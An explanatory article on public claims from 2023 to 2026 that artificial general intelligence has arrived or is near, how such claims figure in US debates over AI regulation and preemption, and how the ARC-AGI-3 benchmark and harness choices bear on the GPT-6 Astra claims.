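# Claims that artificial general intelligence has arrived or is near, and their use in debates over AI regulation

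## What AGI means and what the dispute over its arrival is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Researchers and companies disagree about which tasks count, which humans set the standard and how well the system must do. Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans in nearly every field.

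Since 2023, company leaders, investors and researchers have been saying that AGI is close, and some now say it is here. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, ended the September 2026 press briefing for the company's GPT-6 Astra model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Critics say such claims help companies avoid regulation or responsibility for what their products do. Others reply that people who want regulation give the same claims as their reason.

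The term AGI is older than the companies that now compete over it. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, it was used in the 1990s by a small group of researchers who still hoped to build thinking machines when the field was at a low point. They expected machines to pass the human level sooner or later, and one of them, Ben Goertzel, calls that level "an arbitrary point". Generality and superhuman skill are separate, though popular use has since merged them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (systems that learn by predicting the next word of a text) were general though barely articulate.

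### The main definitions

The best-known definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition uses the labour market as its measure, so a system could meet it without thinking like a human. A system could also qualify despite large failures, because it need only outperform humans at "most" such work. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) objects that economic value is not a property of minds, since an employer may replace a worker purely to save money. OpenAI's later page *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither economic work nor autonomy.

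Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, earlier described AGI as a system that could do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In a January 2026 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said it must have all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all". These include devising a theory of physics as Einstein did, founding a new genre of art and controlling a body. When Kantrowitz suggested that this would be superintelligence, Hassabis answered that individual humans had done these things, so the human brain must be capable of them. He compares AI with the best humans in history, rather than with people doing paid work as OpenAI's charter does. A system that could handle most office jobs but had never had an original idea might satisfy OpenAI's definition but would fail his.

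Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner formerly at Meta, rejects the term. "There is no such thing as general intelligence", he said in a podcast interview (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis replied that he was "just plain incorrect". LeCun and three co-authors give the full argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They hold that evolution made humans good at the tasks that mattered for survival and left them blind to the rest. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, for example, is a great chess player only compared with other people, because it is not hard to write a program that beats him. Hassabis and Elon Musk answered that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder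 and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of any of these, so in practice humans can handle only a sliver of the possible problems. They would replace AGI with the goal of superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also handle tasks that humans cannot.

Yann LeCun objects much more to the term "AGI" than to the idea that machines could reach human-level intelligence. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* covers a lecture in which he said he hates the term but called human-level machine intelligence possible and desirable. Someone who agreed with him about the term could still want laws governing human-level AI.

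Whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, counts as AGI depends on the definition. That year Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared that AGI had arrived, because the language models of the time could do things for which nobody had directly trained them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a paper by thirty-three authors, proposed that an AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 with tests modelled on those psychologists give to people, and concluded that current systems were far ahead of educated humans on some tasks but narrower overall. GPT-4 met the first definition and not the second, even though there was no disagreement about what it could do.

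Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to avoid a yes-or-no verdict by defining levels, from "emerging" through "competent" and "expert" to superhuman AGI. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that their 2025 update rated existing systems as only "emerging". The levels make it easier to say where a system stands, but they don't establish which level should matter to a legislator.

For several years, money depended on whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI pays Microsoft, its partner and investor, a share of its revenue, and under the agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, the payments would last until an expert panel verified AGI. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement under which the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Willison (2026) took this wording to mean the end of the AGI clause.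 When reporters asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

### Arrival, imminence and distance

Public statements about AGI fall into three kinds, and each needs different support. An arrival claim is a statement that AGI already exists. Brockman hedged his by also calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Four faculty members at the University of California San Diego made a plainer one in a Comment for *Nature*, as Johnson reported for the university. Once a speaker defines AGI, anyone with access to the system can check an arrival claim today.

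An imminence claim is a forecast that AGI or superintelligence will exist within a few years. Nobody can check it yet, so its credibility depends on trends, the forecaster's record and anything the forecaster knows that outsiders don't. A distance claim holds that AGI is far off, or that present methods will not reach it. LeCun claimed the latter when he said that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text", as quoted in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*.

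Some statements fit more than one of these categories. In January 2026 Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" his standard, that one or two more breakthroughs were probably necessary, and that AGI was five to ten years away. A company raising money might take that to mean AGI is far off, but a legislator whose bill would take three years to pass and two more to take effect would be right to take it as something close to a claim that AGI is near.

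Claims that AGI is distant can also suit a company facing regulation. Aguilera Briones points out that describing AGI as far off is useful to those who want little regulatory exposure, that announcing it is useful to those raising capital, and that the same firm can do both before different audiences. On that account, the critics' charge ought to apply at least as strongly to claims that AGI is distant, because a rule about a dangerous system can wait if the system is decades away. The critics need a further argument for why nearness would also weaken the case for rules, for instance that a country must not slow down when it is close to AGI. This is the race narrative, the account of AI development as a contest with China that the United States must win.

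### The policy vocabulary

Much of the American argument over AI law concerns who may write it. Preemption means that a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, is one example. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November, Trahan shifted to floor preemption, under which a federal law would override weaker state laws but not stronger ones. At the end of that month, no federal statute overrode state AI laws. The attempts to override them had come from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband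 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In this debate, a moratorium is a fixed period in which states may not enforce their own AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. Temporary preemption is nearly the same thing, and a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 proposed three years of it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes such a term and sees the speed of progress as a reason to let states keep regulating, because "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

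A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Legislators usually define the category by the computing power used in training. The FRONTIER Act covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, had the same threshold and put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

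Neither threshold mentions AGI, so announcing AGI would not bring a company into or out of the scope of these bills. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever fixes the definition of AGI also fixes the moment that "triggers or defers regulation". That was true of payments under the Microsoft contract, and would be true of a statute that used the word. When a law applies above a set number of operations, a claim about AGI can matter only by changing what legislators, officials or voters think.

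Regulatory capture occurs when policy comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. A company can pursue it by blocking a rule, but a large company can also do so by obtaining a rule that it can meet cheaply and its smaller rivals cannot. Asking for regulation therefore does not clear a company of suspicion. Aguilera Briones extends this worry to definitions of AGI. A criterion written by someone who profits from a particular verdict is not necessarily false, but it is less fit to be a public standard, much like a safety standard written by the firm it regulates.

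### What "used to resist regulation" can mean

People who say that companies use AGI claims to resist regulation may mean any of three things, and proving one does not prove the others.

The weakest connection is co-occurrence, where the claim appears beside an argument against a rule. Speeches, hearing transcripts and written submissions can establish this, provided that the researcher also counts how often the same speakers pair AGI with a request for rules, and how often they oppose rules without mentioning AGI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, makes an economic argument for federal preemption of state AI laws. Its chief economist estimates that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.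 An industry that can make economic arguments like this may not need to invoke AGI to oppose regulation.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that promises about a vague and distant future hold investors' attention, displace democratic oversight and make regulation look obsolete. The paper is a theoretical reading of statements and documents from leading figures in AGI. Because the author chose these to build a theory, they can show that claims about AGI occur alongside arguments about regulation, and how the rhetoric works, but not how common the pairing is. Belsunces Gonçalves also treats hype as deliberate and strategic, which is a claim about motive and needs a different kind of evidence.

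A charge about purpose is that the speaker makes the AGI claim in order to block a rule. The best evidence would be internal emails, lobbying plans and drafts, or testimony from staff who were present. Without these, a researcher could check whether a company talks about AGI more when a bill is pending, or describes it differently to investors and legislators. Even a clear pattern could have other explanations, since talk of AGI also attracts capital, customers and recruits, and some speakers plainly believe it. Hassabis has accused rivals of turning AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain", which is a charge of bad motive unrelated to regulation. As a test of sincerity, he asked why a company would bother selling advertisements if AGI were around the corner. The question is fair, though Hassabis is an interested party, and a company that sincerely expected AGI soon might still need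 the money to get there.

The strongest charge is that an AGI claim changed the outcome of a debate over regulation. To support it, a researcher has to say what would have happened without the claim, which transcripts don't show. Changed votes, clauses dropped after particular testimony and legislators' own accounts of their reasons all help. Experiments can measure whether reading an AGI claim changes people's views on regulation, but a change in survey answers may not mean a change in votes. Utah's HB 286 illustrates the difficulty. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate's majority leader in February 2026 calling it "unfixable". This sequence suggests that the letter mattered, but not that a claim about AGI did. Such a claim could have contributed only if it appeared in the letter or in the senators' reasoning.

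The effect of a claim about AGI can also differ from its purpose. A researcher who sincerely believes that AGI is two years away may frighten a legislature into dropping a bill that would slow domestic companies, while a lobbyist who doesn't believe it may make the same claim and persuade nobody.

### What "shifting accountability" can mean

To be accountable, a company must explain what it decided and bear the consequences if the decision does harm. The charge that AGI claims shift accountability away from companies divides in the same way as the charge about regulation.

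To measure co-occurrence, a researcher would look for statements that mention AGI, or a system's autonomy, alongside wording that attributes the decision to the model, governments, competitors or technological progress. The researcher would also have to count statements that give companies more responsibility. Belsunces Gonçalves finds that AGI rhetoric presents the future as unavoidable, which would leave nobody responsible for it. But the same paper describes companies presenting themselves as the rightful stewards of humanity's technological future, a role that carries more responsibility than a vendor's.

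Evidence of purpose would be legal advice, or successive drafts of an incident report in which staff chose the wording to limit liability. Evidence of effect would come from court judgments, regulators' orders, settlements and insurance terms, which show who is held responsible. It would be useful to compare similar harms in which the company did and did not describe its system as a general or autonomous intelligence. Experiments on whom people blame can add to this evidence, with the same limit as before, because public blame and court findings often differ.

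A claim that AGI is near can also create a duty. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and it gives as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Such a claim about a rival would bind OpenAI if someone had the authority to rule it true. Aguilera Briones would ask who wrote any such criterion, who profits from it, who certifies that a system has met it, who can check that from outside, and who may change it. The charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements and names no outside body to decide whether the trigger has been met.

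## The public record: who has said AGI is here or near, from 2023 to 2026

Nobody has the authority to certify AGI, so anyone weighing a claim about it has little to go on beyond the exact words and the speaker's position. The exact words matter because speakers often hedge, and people who repeat their claims often leave out the hedge.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

The current run of claims began in March 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* within days of GPT-4's release. They wrote that the model "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. Using a working definition of intelligence from a group of psychologists, they described where GPT-4 fell short, for example in planning and in learning from experience. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was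 building GPT-4 into its own products. In October, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote, without that qualification, that AGI was already here. Agüera y Arcas worked at Google, which had a rival chatbot on the market.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. He wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, gives 2026 as Amodei's date for AGI and omits the caveat. In March 2025 Anthropic gave the White House a narrower estimate of late 2026 or early 2027.

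Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no date and didn't explain what the traditional understanding was. A month later he wrote that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view", and loosely defined AGI as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields. Altman and Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank is a large investor in OpenAI, have both predicted AGI by 2030, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Barfield notes that forecasts like these help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy.

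In February 2025 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP that ever larger language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI, as Barfield reports. Meta was spending heavily on such models, so the remark went against his employer's interest. He has since left to found a company that works on a different approach, and the same claim now helps him sell it.

Some officials also played down claims that AGI was near. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, disappointing many people who had expected a large advance. Within days David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He was attacking the forecast that one company's model would rapidly improve itself into superintelligence and leave the others behind. Instead, the leading models performed similarly. Sriram Krishnan,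 a White House adviser on AI policy who had also been a venture capitalist, went further and wrote that GPT-5 had in effect disproved the idea of imminent AGI, which he called a harmful distraction. Neither man defined AGI. Sacks's point is compatible with AGI arriving fairly soon if several companies reach it together, but Krishnan's is not. Both men held posts in which they could influence federal AI policy, as few of the executives making the opposite claim did.

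### Arrival claims in early 2026

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital made a much blunter claim in *2026: This is AGI*, published on January 14, 2026, according to the blogger Bruce (2026). Pat Grady, who co-leads the firm, and Sonya Huang, a partner, wrote that "AGI is here, now". They defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and conceded that such an imprecise definition would not settle any philosophical debates.

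Grady and Huang say that figuring things out takes knowledge, reasoning and iteration. On their account, models get knowledge from initial training and gained the ability to reason in late 2024, when OpenAI released one that spends more computing time on each answer. Iteration means trying something, noticing that it has failed and trying again, which they believed coding agents had become able to do only "in the last few weeks". Their main example is an agent that a founder asks to find someone to run relations with software developers. In 31 minutes, it searches LinkedIn, switches to conference talks on YouTube, checks who is active on Twitter and drafts an email to a single candidate. They don't identify the founder or say whether anybody ran this search.

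Some of the essay's figures also fit poorly with its headline. Grady and Huang wrote that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes. They then extended a trend from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and projected that agents would reliably finish a day's worth of expert work by 2028 and a year's worth by 2034. By Sequoia's own projection, an employer who defined AGI as a system that could get through a working day unaided would have to wait about two years.

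Grady and Huang wrote "We are investors" and addressed the essay to founders, whom they told to "saddle up". Their firm was competing hard for shares in AI companies. The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* describes an "all-out charm offensive" to get into a funding round at the chip start-up Etched, during which Grady and Huang both flew with one of Etched's co-founders.

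The four San Diego academics published their Comment in *Nature* at about the same time. They argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either. Other researchers disputed that standard. Because the four weren't selling a model or raising a fund, theirs is the clearest case of people without an obvious commercial motive claiming that AGI had arrived. Hassabis, speaking that January about the same generation of systems, put AGI five to ten years away.

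### Brockman and the launch of GPT-6 Astra

Earlier in 2026, Greg Brockman was still predicting AGI. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he explained to Kantrowitz why OpenAI had just abandoned video generation to concentrate on its language models. He said people had debated how far text models could go, and the company had answered the question: "it is going to go to AGI". He used the claim to justify a business decision about how to allocate scarce computing power.

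By September he had moved to the present tense, though not consistently. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the Astra announcement, he said that "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now". He was less sure which model had done it: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". Somewhere among them, he thought, "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold", which is a claim about public opinion and partly a prediction.

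The interviewer had proposed testing whether a model can go on learning after its training has ended. Brockman replied that people have their own definitions and that AGI is "almost this blurry thing". He cared whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs, and he considered it a detail whether the system stores what it learns in its internal parameters or in written notes. This is the closest he came to a definition. It sets a much lower bar than outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, because a system could adapt to its user and still be worse than a professional at the job.

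Brockman returned to AGI at the end of the interview, when asked whether AI systems would ultimately become uncontrollable. He answered that this was "the core of the moment", and that OpenAI had to treat safety, security and alignment (getting a system to do what people intend) as requirements alongside capability. In that exchange he used the nearness of AGI as a reason for OpenAI to take more care, but he did not ask for a law.

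At the press briefing on September 3, Greg Brockman suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), citing the *Washington Post*, reports that he also said, "I do leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves". In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), he explains that he had once expected a single big moment but that AGI had instead come in bits and pieces. He thought it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI.

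Journalists who covered the briefing reported Brockman's claim differently. Constantin wrote that Brockman had told reporters Astra "qualifies" as AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports the softer claim that Astra "could eventually be seen as the arrival" of AGI, and adds that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached it. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) fits his words best, reporting that he gave his own view and did not declare AGI on OpenAI's behalf.

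OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the product as the most intelligent and best-aligned model in the world and reports its near-perfect score on a test called ARC-AGI-3, but does not declare that the company has built AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* likewise found no formal claim in the launch materials. The announcement for software developers, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, mentions AGI once, saying that a phased release helps to ensure AGI "benefits all of humanity", a phrase from the company's mission statement. A reader could take the sentence to imply that Astra is AGI, but OpenAI could deny having said so.

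Brockman's remark put AGI into the headlines on the day the product went on sale, while the company itself had asserted nothing that a regulator or an investor could hold it to. This was convenient for the company, but no evidence shows that anyone planned it. An executive speaking freely at a company with a cautious legal department would produce the same result.

Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told the magazine that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Brockman has a stake in OpenAI and has given large sums to political groups that campaign on AI policy.

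According to Constantin, Brockman also said at the briefing that the US government had reviewed Astra and found nothing to change. She points out that the review is voluntary and that its terms expressly rule out any power of advance approval. Brockman declined to elaborate when Forlini and other reporters pressed him on what the process involved. In the same briefing, Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that his company might have created AGI, but he did not base any argument about the review on that suggestion.

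Altman himself was less enthusiastic shortly before the launch, when he described AGI on a podcast as "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring its arrival would have no significance. He still conceded that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". He said people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

### Jensen Huang's three statements

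Over six months, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made three statements about the arrival of AGI. Nvidia designs the graphics processors (GPUs) on which companies train and run most large AI models, and OpenAI is one of its biggest customers. Brockman described Nvidia as OpenAI's "preferred partner" in the Stratechery interview, though he also discussed a chip that OpenAI had designed for itself.

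In March he said that AGI had arrived and pointed to the popularity of OpenClaw, software that lets AI agents act on a user's behalf. According to TechSpot, he imagined agents designing online influencers or running digital communities, and thought an AI could run a $1 billion company, though not Nvidia.

On August 26, on Nvidia's earnings call with investors, Jensen Huang said, "For many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI". He then called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point", as quoted in TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter*. The qualifier "for many tasks" conflicts with the usual definitions of AGI, in which "general" excludes systems that are good only at some things. He wanted investors to ask instead whether AI was doing useful work and "generating profitable tokens", and told them the industry needed more computing power.

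Eleven days later, Huang posted on X that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. The summary at the top of *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) repeats the announcement's statement that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, with 400,000 more to come.

His opinion of the technology may not have changed between August and September, since he had already told investors that AGI existed for many tasks. But he played down the label before an audience that wanted to hear about profit, and played it up when a customer launched a product trained on his chips. Both times, his remarks implied that the world needs more GPUs.

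### Alexandr Wang in November

In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what humanity did over the next year would have great consequences. OpenAI executives were already talking about superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, interpreted Wang's post as an implicit response to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The week before, Alpöge had announced that he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, but nobody had verified the proof.

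Despite its verb, Wang's post claims that AGI is near, not that it has arrived. It describes future models that he thought could automate AI research, improve themselves and vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field. He warned that people might lose control of such systems and called for "the whole industry" to depart from its default path. Members of Congress responded by calling for legislation, but Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang himself had not asked the government to intervene or offered to slow Meta down.

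Wang runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, so his warning that superintelligence is close also implies that his laboratory is working on the right thing. He did tell readers not to assume that superintelligence is inevitable, which is unusual for someone promoting the technology. Others rejected the premise, including the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein of the University of New Hampshire, who wrote in response that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lay in the people who control the technology.

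### The statements side by side

| Date | Speaker | Wording or gist | Kind of claim | Definition | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | Bubeck and colleagues, Microsoft | "early (yet still incomplete) version" | Arrival, hedged | Yes | Employer invested in OpenAI |
| Oct 2023 | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | AGI is already here | Arrival | Yes | One author at Google |
| Oct 2024 | Amodei, Anthropic | "could come as early as 2026" | Imminence | Yes | Sells Claude |
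| Jan 2025 | Altman, OpenAI | "we know how to build AGI" | Imminence | No | Sells ChatGPT |
| Feb 2025 | Altman, OpenAI | "coming into view" | Imminence | Loose | Sells ChatGPT |
| Feb 2025 | LeCun, then at Meta | Scaling up language models won't reach human level | Distance | No | Employer built such models |
| Aug 2025 | Sacks, White House | "the Doomer narratives were wrong" | Distance, partly | No | Official, venture capitalist |
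| Aug 2025 | Krishnan, White House | Imminent AGI in effect disproved | Distance | No | Official, former venture capitalist |
| Jan 2026 | Grady and Sonya Huang, Sequoia | "AGI is here, now" | Arrival | Loose | Invests in AI start-ups |
| Jan 2026 | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Five to ten years away | Distance and imminence | Yes | Google sells Gemini |
| Early 2026 | Four San Diego academics | Human-level AI exists | Arrival | Yes | None obvious |
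| Mar 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AGI has arrived | Arrival | Example only | Sells AI chips |
| Aug 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Achieved "for many tasks" | Arrival, partial | No | Sells AI chips |
| By early Sept 2026 | Altman, OpenAI | "sort of" here | Arrival, hedged | No | Sells ChatGPT, planned share sale |
| Sept 3, 2026 | Brockman, OpenAI | "For me personally, I do think we're there" | Arrival, personal | No | As for Altman |
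| Sept 6, 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "AGI has arrived" | Arrival | No | Sells AI chips |
| Nov 2026 | Wang, Meta | "Superintelligence is arriving" | Imminence | Loose | Runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs |

The table is a selection of statements by prominent people that drew attention in English, so it favours executives over academics and bold remarks over dull ones. Its proportions can't reliably show how often people in the industry make such claims, or how many of them privately think that AGI is far away.

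With that limit, eight of the seventeen statements came with a definition, counting the loose ones. Of the nine claims that AGI had arrived, the four with a definition came from researchers and investors. Executives of OpenAI and Nvidia made the other five, all between March and September 2026. The closest any of those five came to a definition in the statement itself was Huang's description of an AI that could run a billion-dollar company. An outsider can't check the five claims without first choosing a standard, as journalists did. Constantin measured Brockman's remark against OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Forlini recalled an older definition as covering all economically valuable work, though the charter's wording is "most".

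Fourteen of the seventeen statements came from people at companies that build, supply or finance AI. Their financial interest is a reason to look closely at the wording, but it doesn't settle whether a claim is true. It also doesn't always favor the same claim. LeCun's statement was awkward for Meta when he made it, and Huang could sell chips as easily by calling AGI senseless as by saying it had arrived.

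Altman made the largest revision. In January 2025 he said his company knew how to build AGI, and by the time Astra was ready he was calling AGI an irrelevant term for something that might or might not already exist. Huang changed his emphasis and then changed it back. Brockman first described AGI's arrival as a single recognisable moment and later as happening in bits and pieces. His revision has the most practical consequence, because a law or contract meant to take effect when AGI arrives would then have no start date.

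## Testing the claims: benchmarks, definitions and expert surveys

Even if AGI arrives piece by piece, as Brockman came to think, someone has to decide how many pieces are enough. People test claims about AGI by running systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, by comparing systems with a written definition, or by asking researchers and forecasters when they expect AGI to exist. A benchmark score can establish what one system did under stated conditions, but concluding from it that AGI has arrived also requires a definition. Surveys mostly concern claims that AGI is near, and until the forecast year comes they can establish only what people believe.

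### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Much of the talk of AGI in September 2026 rested on a score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. At each step a system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of the moves it may make, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Nobody tells it the rules, the goal or which cells form an object, so it has to find these out by trying things.

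The score depends on how few moves a system uses as well as on whether it finishes the levels. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games and calculated the median number of moves among those who finished each level. A system gets 100% only if it finishes every level in no more moves than that median. This is a higher bar than average human performance, because the median excludes players who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its reasoning is sound.

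Every leading AI system scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out in March 2026, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, both on games that the foundation does not publish.

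The two runs used the same model but different harnesses, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and retries during a test. The foundation's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and between moves the model keeps only the notes it has written. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises a game's record when that record grows too long.

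OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July, after Sol did badly. Its engineers found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and some short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. The foundation replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder.

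OpenAI's objection is a good one when a model is compared with people. Someone playing one of these games doesn't forget her reasoning after each move, and the adapter gives the model no hints about the games. Any developer can switch on the same features, so customers can also use the setup that scored 99.9%. But comparisons between models have to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played with the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's score.

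Memory improved Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". With the standard harness, it reached 62.7% only at the maximum setting.

Outside engineers have raised scores further by supplying a method, so some of the credit for those scores belongs to them. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens and then plans with it. They report about 99% on the public games with two Claude models older than Astra. The foundation has not verified this score. When a game went badly, the team reran it with a second model and kept the better result.

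| Model | Result | Standard harness | Provider's own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | Mar 2026 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | Public games only |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Dec 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Dec 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Dec 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's annual results. The model with the perfect score was not the best on the standard harness, so a reader who sees only one column could misidentify the leading model.

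Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The ARC Prize foundation had expected people to keep using fewer moves than machines even after machines learned to finish the games. It still sees that pattern with brute-force methods, but leading models that have worked out a game's mechanics generally use about as many moves as people do. Greg Kamradt of the foundation called Astra "a meaningful step change" in a comment that OpenAI put on its launch page.

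The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI. By its definition, an AGI would have to learn every skill that people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 covers a narrow family of games with fixed mechanics and definite goals, and the foundation had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra did not do. On this view, the benchmark can provide evidence against a claim of AGI but can't establish one. Mike Knoop, a co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

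A result from ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, supports the caution. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than any commercial chatbot has, scored 35.69% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Nobody would call that model general. The foundation now plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. It never said the earlier goal was AGI, which answers critics who might accuse it of changing the standard.

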